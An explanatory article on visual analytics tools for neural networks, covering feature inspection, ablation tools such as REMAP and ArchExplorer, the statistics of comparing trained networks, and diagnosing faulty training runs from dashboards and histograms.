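# Visual analytics tools for inspecting neural networks and their training, and what they let users verify

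## What are visual analytics tools for neural networks, and what counts as verifying something with one?

A visual analytics tool is an interactive program that combines computation with linked pictures so that a person can explore a question and test the answer. Tools for neural networks show a network's layers, its training and its internal activity, and they let the user select, filter or change something and watch the effect. Developers use them to find out why a network makes mistakes and to choose between designs. Teachers use simpler ones to show beginners how a network learns. People want these tools because a training procedure sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from them.

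### The parts of a network

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The pixels of a photograph go in, for example, and a probability for each of "dog", "cat" and "bear" comes out. In between sit units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant and f is often the rule "replace negative numbers by zero". The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. Units that share inputs and send their outputs to the same place form a layer, and each layer passes its activations to the next. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, what kind each one is and which feeds which, but not the values of the weights, so two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight.

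Training sets the network's weights. A program feeds the network batches of examples with known answers, called the training data, and computes a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. It then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch, and training usually takes several. Developers also measure the loss on examples kept out of training, called the validation data, because a network can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones.

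Almost every discussion of these tools includes two other kinds of picture, attribution maps and projections. An attribution map scores each part of an input by its estimated influence on the output. For a photograph, it is usually a heatmap over the pixels. A projection plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions. If a layer has 500 units, each photograph produces a list of 500 activations, and the projection gives each photograph a position on the screen. Photographs with similar lists are meant to land near each other. Both pictures are estimates that depend on the method used to produce them.

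### What a user sees and does

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, the first broad survey of the field, found that most tools use a common set of visualizations. They show the architecture as a diagram of boxes and connecting lines, the loss as a line chart over the epochs, and the activations of many examples as a projection. Users can usually also pick out one example and follow it through the layers. Linking these views makes them a tool for analysis. For example, a user who draws a loop around a stray cluster in the projection sees the photographs in that cluster highlighted in a list, together with the network's answers for them. ActiVis, which engineers and data scientists at Facebook used on their own models, links views in this way and lets the user define a group of examples and compare its activations with those of a single example, perhaps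 one that the network got wrong.

A user can examine a network's architecture (which layers it needs), its training (when and where the loss stopped falling) or a single decision (why it labeled a photograph "bear") with such a tool. TensorBoard, which Google ships with its TensorFlow programming library, shows the architecture as an interactive graph and the training as charts that update as the network learns.

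*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool with six linked views for language models. A single unit in a language model tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The entries in this list are called features. In the model that Li and colleagues used, each layer's 2,304 activations become 16,384 features. Another language model wrote a short label for each feature based on texts that strongly activate it.

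In one of their usage scenarios, a worked example in which an expert operates the tool, the user types "plant" and accepts a more precise wording of the query. A chart of all the layers shows that the closest matches are early in the model, and the user opens layer 4. In a projection of that layer's features, the user finds feature 983, labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The next view plots sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they fit the label. The user opens a text that activates the feature strongly but fits the label badly, and finds that it uses "plant" to mean a factory. The user then types new sentences to see which words activate the feature, and finally strengthens or suppresses the feature while the model continues a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature produces more botanical vocabulary, and suppressing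 it steers the text away from plants.

### How the field grew

Hohman and colleagues list a 2005 interactive system for visualizing neural networks, but they trace the recent popularity of such visualizations to 2014 work by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, which projected what a network had learned back into pixels. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of visual analytics for explaining networks to 2015 and 2016. Of the 67 systems it reviewed, one appeared in each of those years and 19 in 2020, the peak. The review excludes teaching tools and tools that only monitor performance, so its counts reflect work on explaining decisions and learned features more than work on supervising training. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time, were the usual subject until 2018. By 2021, transformers,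 the design behind today's language models, appeared in 42% of the papers.

The shift towards language models has continued. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers from across machine learning, published between 2016 and 2025 at IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference. They describe an early period of image and recurrent networks, a more varied one from 2019 to 2021, and a third, from 2022, in which language models dominate. Over the whole decade, convolutional networks still lead, with 24.5% of the papers against 19.6% for language models and transformers. Typed instructions for operating the tools were practically absent before 2022 and have spread quickly since, mostly alongside the mouse and menus. According to *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), a survey of interpretation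 methods for language models, many tools also let users edit the words of an input, or the attention weights that govern how much one word draws on another, and see what changes.

### Reading, pattern and cause

Verifying a belief with a tool means running a test that could have contradicted it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argues for this standard. It says that research on the inner workings of networks has relied too heavily on intuition, sometimes reaching misleading conclusions, and that researchers should use intuitions as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment can refute.

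Suppose a tool shows the photographs that most activate each unit of an image classifier. For one unit, these are photographs of dogs. The user concludes that the unit is a dog detector and that the network relies on it to recognise dogs. Looking at more of these photographs does not test that conclusion, because the tool chose them all for their high activation. The example also involves three claims that need different tests.

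One claim is that the user has read the picture correctly. They might have misread it because the strip belongs to the neighbouring unit, or because the order runs from weak to strong. Such mistakes are easy to make. In the ConceptViz plot of sample texts, for example, blue marks high activation and red marks low, the reverse of what many people expect from a heatmap. Asking the user a question about the display with a known answer is enough to test the reading, but a correct answer only establishes what is on the screen, not anything about the network.

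The next claim is that the unit really does respond to dogs in general and to little else. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example of how a check can miss the correct label. Six photographs show, in order, a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit in this example activates on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". The table scores four candidate labels in three ways.

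| Label | Share of activating photographs that fit the label | Share of fitting photographs that activate the unit | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A user who inspects only the activating photographs, as in the strip, cannot tell whether the right label is "pet" or "animal". Trying only dog photographs doesn't solve the problem, because they all activate the unit and the user will keep the label "dog". The overlap, which is the number of photographs that both fit the label and activate the unit divided by the number that do either, identifies the right label because it counts both kinds of error. To test the label "dog", a user therefore needs to look for cats that activate the unit and dogs that don't.

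A classifier with thousands of units will contain some that favour dogs by luck, so it also helps to check how often the same pattern appears in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The test compared the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews with whether each review was favourable, and found some statistically significant correlations. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove these, but the paper points to harder cases in which an effect looks large compared with chance but unremarkable compared with a randomised network. Its proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the same architecture with random weights.

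The last claim is that the pattern causes the behaviour, meaning that the network answers "dog" partly because this unit is active. A user cannot determine whether this is true by examining a strip of photographs.

### Looking and intervening

An observational view is a picture of what a network contains or does, made without changing it. The strip of dogs is one, and so are the loss curve and the projection. An intervention is a deliberate change to the network, its input or its internal state, made to see what follows. The user might paint the dog out of the photograph, or set the unit's activation to zero and run the photograph again. (Switching off part of a trained network in this way is in-place ablation; retraining ablation removes the part and trains the reduced network afresh.)

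Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for single units of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They did not use an interactive tool, but many tools show users labels like these. They sampled 300 units from the 0.6% with the best-scoring labels. In the observational test, the units activated on 64% of the texts that their labels picked out, and the labels picked out half of the texts on which the units activated.

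The high scores had come from a test that even inaccurate labels could easily pass. For each unit, it used the five excerpts with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that activates only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers, yet it will probably get a perfect score because "2001" is unlikely to appear in the five random excerpts.

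For the intervention, Huang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is", but with the unit's activation taken from a run on a different year. If the model gets the year from that unit, its answer should change to match. They found no evidence that the units played the causal role their labels suggested. A network's activations can encode information that an observer could read from them but that the network doesn't use.

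Interventions can also mislead. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that setting a unit to zero shows whether the network depends on it, but not whether the unit's description is right. If a unit labeled "dog" actually responds to pets in general, switching it off may well impair dog recognition, and the user will take that as confirmation of the wrong label. An intervention can also miss a unit's role. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which several pathways are each sufficient for the same output. When one is switched off, the others compensate, so an unchanged output does not prove that the unit played no part in the original one.

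The plant scenario includes all the steps: reading the plot, checking new sentences and intervening. Its weakness is the choice of sentence. A sentence about a garden is likely to lead to talk of plants anyway, so the experiment could show that the feature pushes text towards botany, but not what the feature does when "plant" means a factory. A sentence about a power station would have tested the user's belief more stringently.

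Many tools don't let users change anything. Of the 67 systems La Rosa and colleagues classified, 37 only let the user look, 20 let the user alter the input, and 10 let the user alter the model itself. They counted only six that support verification as well as exploration. Xing and colleagues looked instead at what users did, and found that 60.3% of the papers they examined report a concrete action taken through the tool, such as adjusting a training setting or correcting labels, while 15.2% report no action. An action becomes a test only when somebody compares the result with what they had expected.

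### What makes something a fault

A fault is a defect in the data, code, architecture, training or learned behaviour that someone can confirm independently of the visualisation that suggested it. An odd shape in a projection does not count as a fault until someone has confirmed a defect this way. If a cluster in a projection suggests that some training photographs are mislabelled, the user can open the files and check. If an attribution map suggests that a classifier recognises dogs by the grass they stand on, the user can test the classifier on photographs of cats on grass.

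An error on the screen may also lie in a label rather than in the network. The pet unit labeled "dog" may be working perfectly well. Language models now both write and grade the labels for features, with no known correct answers to check either step against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one of the newest tools, is designed around this problem. It guides the user through a series of judgements to sort features into five categories. One is for features with good labels. Two are for labels that miss something the activating texts share, either in spelling and word form or in topic and tone. The last two are for defective features, which either respond to texts with nothing in common or split a single concept arbitrarily with another feature. The user can fix a bad label by rewriting it, but fixing a bad feature may require training the autoencoder again.

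With no correct labels to check against, the tool compares labels from three separate language-model procedures and scores them on three measures. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among the labels as a sign of reliability but concede that the procedures may share the same biases. Such agreement is not independent confirmation, so the tool also has a person read the activating texts before accepting a label.

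## What does removing or changing a layer show?

Developers rarely know in advance which layers a network will need. The most direct way to test one layer is to train a copy of the network without it and compare the two. REMAP (Rapid Exploration of Model Architectures and Parameters) lets users do this in a few clicks. Cashman, Perer and colleagues built it for people who want a small, accurate image classifier but have only ordinary hardware to search for one (*Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate*, 2019).

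Cashman and colleagues first interviewed four people who design networks, three of them doctoral students and one working in industry. Three said they start from a network they already know to be good. Three run ablations on it, then replace or adjust the layers that mattered least. Two complained about having to write new code for every version. The researchers also asked what a person could add to a fully automated search for architectures. All four answered that a person would add nothing if the data were clean and time and computing power were plentiful. Three thought a person could help when resources are short, by steering the search toward more promising designs.

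### From a hundred models to one

REMAP handles networks whose layers form a single chain. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter responds to one local pattern. A max-pooling layer has no weights. It keeps only the largest number in each small block of activations, which shrinks the grid that the next layer receives. A dense layer connects each of its units to every input. A dropout layer switches off random units during training to discourage memorisation.

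REMAP first generates 100 random chains of layers. It draws a first layer and its settings, then draws each following layer from a table of probabilities based on rules of thumb. One rule is that a convolution should not follow a dense layer, because the dense layer does not preserve the image's spatial layout. REMAP then trains each of the 100 networks for ten epochs, which takes about four hours on a laptop.

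The user then sees the networks as circles on a chart of accuracy against number of parameters (the weights and constants that training sets). The interesting networks lie along one edge of the cloud of circles, where no other network is both smaller and more accurate. Two projections rearrange the same circles. In one, neighbours have similar structures, measured by how much work it would take to turn one chain of layers into the other. In the other, neighbours give similar answers to the same test images, including the same wrong answers. Networks with quite different layers can be far apart in the first projection and close together in the second. One of the four builders started from a network that was good at recognising birds and tried its neighbours in the second projection, looking for one that was good at both birds and cats.

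REMAP lets the user run ablations on a chosen baseline network. It makes one copy of the network for each layer, with that layer removed, trains each copy for as many epochs as the baseline, and lists the changes in accuracy and size. The user can also request variations, which randomly insert, remove or replace layers or change their settings, and can restrict which of these changes are allowed at each layer. The user can also edit the chain of layers by hand.

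The first version had no handcrafting. Two months after the interviews, the same four builders tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They looked for the most accurate network, and then for one with under 100,000 parameters that did well on birds and cats. All four settled on a network for each task, and all wanted finer control. The random variations produced many networks that did not interest them, and one builder objected to spending time on a network without its convolutional layer, because it was bound to be worse. Another said that rough control suits exploration, but that "sometimes we need precise control" to understand how architecture affects performance. In response, Cashman and colleagues added handcrafting and let users choose which layers to ablate.

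The study does not report how accurate the builders' networks were, so it gives no evidence that they found better networks with the tool than they would have by writing code. It does give some evidence that the tool suits the way these four people work, which is unsurprising because their wishes had shaped it.

### Did the pooling layer do harm?

The fullest example of REMAP in use is a scenario about an invented data scientist, Leon, who needs to classify sketches into ten classes on old mobile phones. He picks the smallest of the promising networks, with about 1,600 parameters and 81% accuracy, and runs ablations, variations and finally some designs of his own.

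| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | about 1,600 | 81% |
| First pooling layer removed | 11,900 | 90% |
| Convolutional layer removed | 100 | 36% |
| Convolution widened from 32 to 128 filters, a later pooling layer made coarser | 6,400 | 84% |
| First pooling layer removed, second convolution added, fewer filters | 8,300 | 91% |
| First pooling layer removed, more filters, later pooling layers made coarser | 33,300 | 90% |

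Leon chooses the network with 8,300 parameters. Accuracy rose by nine points without the first pooling layer, but the network also became seven times larger. A larger network can often fit its data better whatever its layers are, so the gain may not mean that the pooling layer was harmful.

Removing the first pooling layer added about 10,000 parameters, although pooling has no weights. The reported sizes are consistent with the final layer growing to take a larger input. A convolution with 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights has 320 parameters, counting one constant per filter. If pooling reduces its output to a 2 × 2 grid, the final layer receives 2 × 2 × 32 = 128 numbers and needs 1,290 parameters to connect them to ten classes, for a total of 1,610. Without the first pooling layer, the grid would be 6 × 6, the final layer would need 11,530 parameters and the total would be 11,850. The ablation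 therefore changed the size of the final layer as well as removing the pooling.

One more run would distinguish between the two explanations. Leon could keep the pooling layer and widen the convolution until the network has about 11,900 parameters, which by the same arithmetic takes 237 filters. If this network also reaches 90%, size is enough to explain the gain. If it stays in the low eighties, the pooling layer was the problem, presumably because it blurred the pen strokes before any filter was applied. He could also remove the pooling layer and cut the convolution to four filters, for a total of about 1,500 parameters. If that run failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because four filters may be too few.

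The other rows of the table support the pooling explanation. Quadrupling the parameters with the first pooling layer in place gained only three points, while the networks without that layer all scored about 90%, whether they had 8,300 parameters or 33,300. All of these comparisons are confounded, though. For example, the variation with 128 filters also made a later pooling layer coarser, which could have lowered its score. This is the practical reason for the builders' request, because a random variation may change two things at once, while a user who can handcraft a network can change one thing and hold the size constant.

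Without its convolution, the network has 100 parameters, which is what a final layer needs to connect nine numbers to ten classes. The run therefore compares the baseline with a classifier that receives a drawing shrunk to about nine pixels. The drop to 36% confirms that the network needs something between the pooling and the final layer, but it gives little evidence about whether that has to be a convolution.

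### Training again or switching off

REMAP's ablations are all retraining ablations, which test whether an architecture can learn the task without a part. An in-place ablation tests whether a particular trained network depends on that part. The two can give very different numbers for the same layer. If Leon set the output of his only convolutional layer to zero in the trained baseline, the final layer would receive only zeros and give the same answer for every drawing, so accuracy would be 10% with ten equally common classes. The network retrained without that layer reached 36% because its final layer had learned to classify the shrunken drawing.

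Removing a part from a trained network usually lowers performance more than retraining the network without it. If the first drop is large and the second is small, the network uses the part but could have learned to perform nearly as well without it. The drop can also be larger after retraining. For example, dropout layers do nothing after training, so switching one off in a finished network doesn't change its answers, but a network trained without it may memorise its training examples and do worse on new ones.

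Some parts don't allow a simple in-place test. If Leon deleted the pooling layer from the trained baseline, the final layer would receive 1,152 numbers but have weights for only 128.

Single units are easier to switch off, and several tools let users do it. *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models* (Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues, 2021) describes one called VisLRPDesigner. It takes the network's score for one answer and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer according to their estimated contributions. In one use case, a network labels a street scene "street sign". When the user removes a group of high-scoring units from an early layer, the top answer becomes "parking meter". Removing low-scoring units has little effect.

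This is better evidence than the scores alone, because the removal could have left the answer unchanged. But it comes from only one photograph, and the removed units had unusually large activations as well as high scores. Zeroing large activations disturbs a network more than zeroing small ones, whatever the units contribute to "street sign". A fairer comparison would remove units that are just as active but have low scores. More generally, an in-place ablation gives later layers a combination of activations that they may never have received in training, which may cause some of the damage. Activation patching reduces this problem because the replacement activation comes from a real input.

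### When two parts do the same job

Both kinds of ablation can miss parts that matter if they remove only one part at a time. Suppose that filters A and B both respond to vertical edges, and that the next layer can work with either. Removing either filter leaves the network's accuracy at 90%, but removing both lowers it to 70%. Single ablations would give each filter an importance of zero, and a developer who deleted both on that basis would lose 20 points of accuracy.

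Removing parts together can reveal redundancy, but the number of ablations grows quickly. A network with ten layers needs ten single ablations, 45 to cover every pair, and 1,023 to cover every combination. REMAP's small networks take one to three minutes each to train, so testing every pair would take between 45 minutes and two and a quarter hours on the laptop. For large networks, testing even the pairs is infeasible, so the user needs a way to guess which parts are redundant with each other.

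*A Methodology for Neural Network Architectural Tuning Using Activation Occurrence Maps* (Garcia, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that shows, for each filter and each class of image, how often each position in the filter's output is active. Filters with nearly identical maps for every class are probably responding to the same thing. The user groups them, keeps the one that best distinguishes between classes, and removes the rest together. To test this guess, the user freezes the remaining filters, retrains the later layers and checks the accuracy. This procedure falls between the two kinds of ablation because only the later layers can adapt to the removal.

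Garcia and colleagues reduced the first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits from 16 filters to five. Accuracy was 96.96% before and 96.93% after one epoch of retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network, they cut the first layer from 64 filters to 20, and accuracy rose from 80.54% to 81.20%. These results show that most of the removed filters were dispensable. They don't show that removal improved the CIFAR-10 network, because the reduced network had an extra epoch of training. Establishing that would have required giving the full network an extra epoch too.

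Another of their experiments has a subtler flaw. For each class, they kept only the filters in one layer that favoured that class, and accuracy on images of that class rose. They describe no retraining here, so this was an in-place ablation. But they measured accuracy only on those images. A network that answered "cat" to everything would score 100% on cats, and removing the filters that favour other animals may well have made the network more likely to answer "cat" whatever the image. Counting how often it called other things cats would have shown whether this happened.

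### How large a difference has to be

Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead if the difference is small. A test set is a sample of all the images that the network might meet, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a network with true accuracy p tested on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. About two thirds of such test sets would give a score within 0.3 points of the network's true accuracy. When two networks are tested on the same images, some of the random error cancels, because a hard image is often hard for both. The standard error of the difference then depends on the number of images that only one network gets right. With 600 such images, it is about √600/10,000, or 0.25 points.

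Training also adds variation, because it starts from random weights and usually shuffles the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so training the same architecture with two seeds produces two networks with somewhat different accuracies. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Combined with the sampling error of 0.3 points, this gives a single score a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58 points. Averaging over five seeds per architecture would reduce the seeds' share to 0.22 points but would not reduce the sampling error, because all five networks are tested on the same examples.

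REMAP trains each network once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. The nine-point gain in the sketch example is too large to plausibly be luck, but the difference between 91% and 90% could be. Leon's preferred network may therefore be no more accurate than the one that only lacks the first pooling layer. It is certainly smaller, since a parameter count has no sampling error, and that may be reason enough to choose it for old phones. The rise from 80.54% to 81.20% that Garcia and colleagues found could also be due to the choice of random seed.

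Choosing the best of many networks makes this problem worse. If 100 architectures are all 90% accurate on average, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.58 points, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 91.5%. A developer who reports this score will show an improvement of 1.5 points where there is none. With ten architectures, the expected excess is still 0.9 points. These figures are somewhat too high because real scores are not fully independent when all the networks are tested on the same data.

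Whether the whole excess is an illusion depends on what the developer wants to claim. A lucky seed produces weights that really are better, so a developer who ships those weights keeps the benefit, but lucky test images don't improve the network. To estimate the chosen network's accuracy, the developer only needs to test it on images that played no part in the choice. To claim that its architecture is better, the developer also has to retrain it and its rivals with new seeds.

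### Comparing whole families of architectures

Users can compare many networks at once instead of relying on a single pair of runs. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ArchExplorer, a tool for making such comparisons. Its main example covers 423,624 small architectures whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 other researchers had already recorded, so the user has almost nothing to train.

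The tool measures the similarity of two architectures by graph edit distance, the lowest total cost of the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. This works for architectures with branches and shortcuts, whereas REMAP's drawings can only represent simple chains. The tool groups the architectures by these distances and packs similar ones side by side. Yuan and colleagues point out that a projection like REMAP's may not place similar architectures together, because it has to flatten all the distances into two dimensions. This matters if users treat neighbouring architectures as experiments, as one of their experts did when comparing the study of neighbours to an ablation study.

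An expert using the tool concluded that max-pooling layers "probably downgrade accuracy". This conclusion has the same problem as the sketch example. Each architecture has at most five layers, so using more of them for pooling leaves fewer for convolutions with weights, and networks with more pooling will tend to have fewer parameters. To support the conclusion, the expert trained one network without pooling (95.1% accurate) and one with a single pooling layer (93.9%), then compared where they were most active in 100 images. The network with pooling responded to distracting parts of the image in 76% of cases, against 34% for the one without. This comparison describes a difference between the two networks but doesn't show that pooling caused it.

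The same expert handled another question better. Some networks with four convolutions unexpectedly did as well as networks with five. To rule out size as the explanation, he selected networks with about 40 million parameters from each group, and found that the successful ones with four convolutions had more shortcuts between layers. A second expert described a still better design from earlier work, which tested whether a certain layer belongs before or after another in a transformer. This expert had built pairs of transformers of various widths and depths, and the two in each pair differed only in the order of those layers. A difference that recurs across many such pairs is unlikely to come from one lucky random seed or one unusual size.

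Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the experts' eight rules were useful by making an automated search method skip every architecture that broke a rule. In one family of architectures, the computing time fell from 1,635 to 822 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and the accuracy of the result was 98.10% instead of 97.99%. In another, the time also halved and the accuracy was the same. The rules therefore worked as shortcuts, but the test doesn't show whether the reasons behind them are right. If networks with a lot of pooling do badly only because they are small, skipping them saves just as much time.

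### People, search algorithms and agents

Cashman and colleagues call REMAP more efficient than fully automated search. They contrast its four hours of preparation on a laptop with automated searches that took 1,800 and 3,150 GPU days. But those searches were meant to reach record accuracy with large networks, and nobody compared them with REMAP on the same task.

*NAS-Navigator* (Tyagi, Xie and Mueller, 2020) came closer to a direct comparison. The tool trains one large template network that contains every candidate as a subset of its connections. To score a candidate, it sets the weights of all the other connections to zero and measures the accuracy of what remains. This is large-scale in-place ablation, and it is fast because the candidates are not trained separately. However, each candidate is scored using weights that were trained alongside connections it no longer has. An evolutionary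 algorithm combines the connections that score well into new candidates, while the user watches and can remove parts of the template or restrict the search to one region of a projection.

Six users, three of them experts, had to reach a target range of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a related dataset. The experts needed 0.6 to 0.9 GPU days and the non-experts 0.8 to 1.5, while the algorithm running alone took 1.4 to 2.0. But the algorithm alone had the lowest error on CIFAR-10, at 2.6%, compared with 2.83% for the experts and 3.2% for the non-experts. The users could stop when they reached the target, so part of the time they saved comes from how the task was set up. Within these limits, the result is consistent with what REMAP's four builders had said, that people save computing time but an automated search with enough time does at least as well without them.

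Besides working faster, users can test results they doubt, as one expert did. The scores favoured large 7 × 7 filters in the third layer of a network, contrary to the expert's experience. The expert therefore limited the search to candidates with such filters, found that most of them scored well, and accepted the result. These candidates could have scored poorly, but the test relied on the same shared weights as the original scores.

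Since then, AI agents have taken over much of the work that REMAP was meant to spare its users. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes ablations of a new method and a coding agent writes and runs them. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) builds on a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, reads the validation score, and keeps or reverts the edit. Such a loop can keep edits that scored well only by chance. If an agent made 100 edits with no real effect and kept each one that beat the best score so far, it would keep about four of them. Training the finalists for longer reduces this risk somewhat. The system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives each design a short trial and reserves full training for a final stage. It also instructs the model that repairs faulty code not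 to alter the architecture, because a change would make it unclear which design the score belonged to.

In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs ablations on programs that predict how altering a gene changes a cell's activity. The agent first reproduces the published result as a baseline. It then makes each change in a separate copy of the code, retrains the model and uses the outcome to choose the next experiment. It completed 92.0% of its ablations, 12 points more than human experts, and identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy. Xia and colleagues define a component's importance as the change in score when only that component is removed, and call it critical if the change is at least 5%. By this definition, neither of two redundant components is critical. The 93.3% therefore measures how well the agent recovers a ranking of single removals without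 running all of them.

Agents still need to choose informative experiments. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) gave language models the text of 83 research papers up to the description of the method, then compared the ablations the models proposed with those in the full papers. The score combined how many proposals matched with how many of the original ablations they covered. Ten doctoral students scored 0.66, and GPT-5.4, the best model tested but since superseded, scored 0.43. The models were much better at proposing to remove a component than to modify one. When they proposed modifications, they tended to vary numerical settings instead of suggesting a meaningful replacement. In the papers, 59% of the ablations were modifications. The run missing from the sketch example, which keeps the pooling layer and enlarges the convolution, is also a modification.

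## Can watching training reveal why it went wrong?

When a network has trained badly, its developer usually wants to know what went wrong before starting another run, and the first place to look is the record of the last one. Training dashboards such as TensorBoard plot this record while the network learns. The plots are good evidence that something went wrong, and often of when, but much weaker evidence of why, because different faults can produce the same curve.

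### What the plots record

For a classifier, the loss on one example is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. With ten classes, a network that has learned nothing should give each class a probability of about 1/10, so its loss should start near ln 10, or 2.30. A much higher first value means the untrained network gives high probability to wrong classes, often because its starting weights or its inputs are too large. If the loss is still 2.30 after several epochs, the network has probably learned nothing.

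To lower the loss, the training program calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased. It then updates the weight:

new w = w − ηg

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Plots of gradient size by layer show whether the gradient reaches the whole network. The gradient in an early layer is roughly a product with one factor for each layer after it. If every factor is 0.25, ten layers shrink the gradient about a millionfold and the early layers hardly learn, a problem called vanishing gradients. If every factor is 2, the gradient grows about a thousandfold and the updates may become far too large.

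Looking at gradients and weight changes together helps locate a problem. Suppose one layer's weights have not changed after a training step. If their gradient is missing or zero, the problem lies somewhere between that layer and the loss. If the gradient is not zero, the problem lies in the optimizer, which applies the updates and may never have received that layer's weights. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) builds this distinction into a library of automatic checks. The library gives only a warning for a zero gradient, because some designs deliberately start a layer at zero.

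A histogram of a layer's activations over many examples can expose other problems. If a layer outputs zero for every example, it passes no information to the next layer. If its values are all positive where the design calls for both signs, the layer probably ends in the wrong activation function (the f in the formula for a unit), usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Different faults, same curve

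The table lists four common patterns, some of the faults that can produce each, and a first step towards telling those faults apart. Softmax turns a classifier's final outputs into probabilities that add up to one.

| Pattern | Faults that can produce it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays at chance | Learning rate far too high or too low; missing softmax; weights that the optimizer never updates | Compare the weights before and after one update |
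| Loss becomes "not a number" | Learning rate too high; inputs on too large a scale; invalid values in the data | Search the inputs for invalid values |
| Training and validation loss both level off early | Network too small; too much dropout; missing activation functions; learning rate too low | Read the architecture, then change one setting and retrain |
| Training loss falls while validation loss rises | Memorised training examples; validation data unlike the training data | Compare how the program prepares the two sets |

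Manke, Wardat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs*, argue that developers who rely on tools that monitor training often need several rounds of fixes, because one symptom has many possible causes. In their example, from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, a developer's image classifier had low accuracy on both the training and the test images. The reply blamed a lack of data (15 images for each of 15 classes) and a lack of convolutional layers, and suggested a lower learning rate. A shortage of data usually leads to high accuracy on the training images and low accuracy on new ones, so low accuracy on both points to another cause. Choosing between the remaining explanations would take more training runs.

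A fault can also leave a loss curve that looks healthy. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that had to predict numbers, some of them negative, although its last layer ended in ReLU and could not output anything below zero. Its loss still fell during training. To see why, suppose that the correct answers are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and that the loss is the mean squared error. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.33, and one that is perfect on the positive answers and outputs zero for the rest has a loss of 0.17. The developer would see the loss halve and then level off, as it does in many good runs. A histogram of the outputs next to one of the correct answers would expose the fault.

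Sometimes even comparing a run's plots with those of a correct run doesn't help much. *TTrace* (2025) describes a fault in software that spreads training over several devices. The loss and gradient curves stayed so close to those of a correct run that a 3% gap in loss took 4,000 iterations, or more than six hours, to appear. Most developers have no correct run to compare with.

### From whole experiments to single units

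Researchers have therefore built tools that show more than the loss. Nicola Pezzotti and colleagues presented an early one, DeepEyes, in 2017. It analysed an image network during training, showed which layers had stabilised, and let the user search those layers for filters that responded to nothing or to everything.

*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) presents a tool with three linked levels. The top level is a family tree of all the networks the developer has tried. Double-clicking a network opens its layers, and double-clicking a layer opens its units and strongest weights. The user can apply a histogram or another chart to any part, and pointing at a layer highlights every chart that belongs to it. The tool can also colour the layers by a statistic such as skew, so that the user doesn't have to open them one by one. All this requires a lot of stored data, about 70 gigabytes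 for eighteen handwritten-digit networks that were each saved eleven times during training.

One of their usage scenarios involves a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from the list. Training also pushes these lists towards a normal distribution, so that a random list will produce a plausible new image. A fictional developer can't get good reconstructions and a good distribution at the same time. He uses the colouring to find two layers with strongly skewed activations. A histogram shows only positive values, and the layer's diagram shows a ReLU he had added by mistake. After he removes it and retrains, the new network is better.

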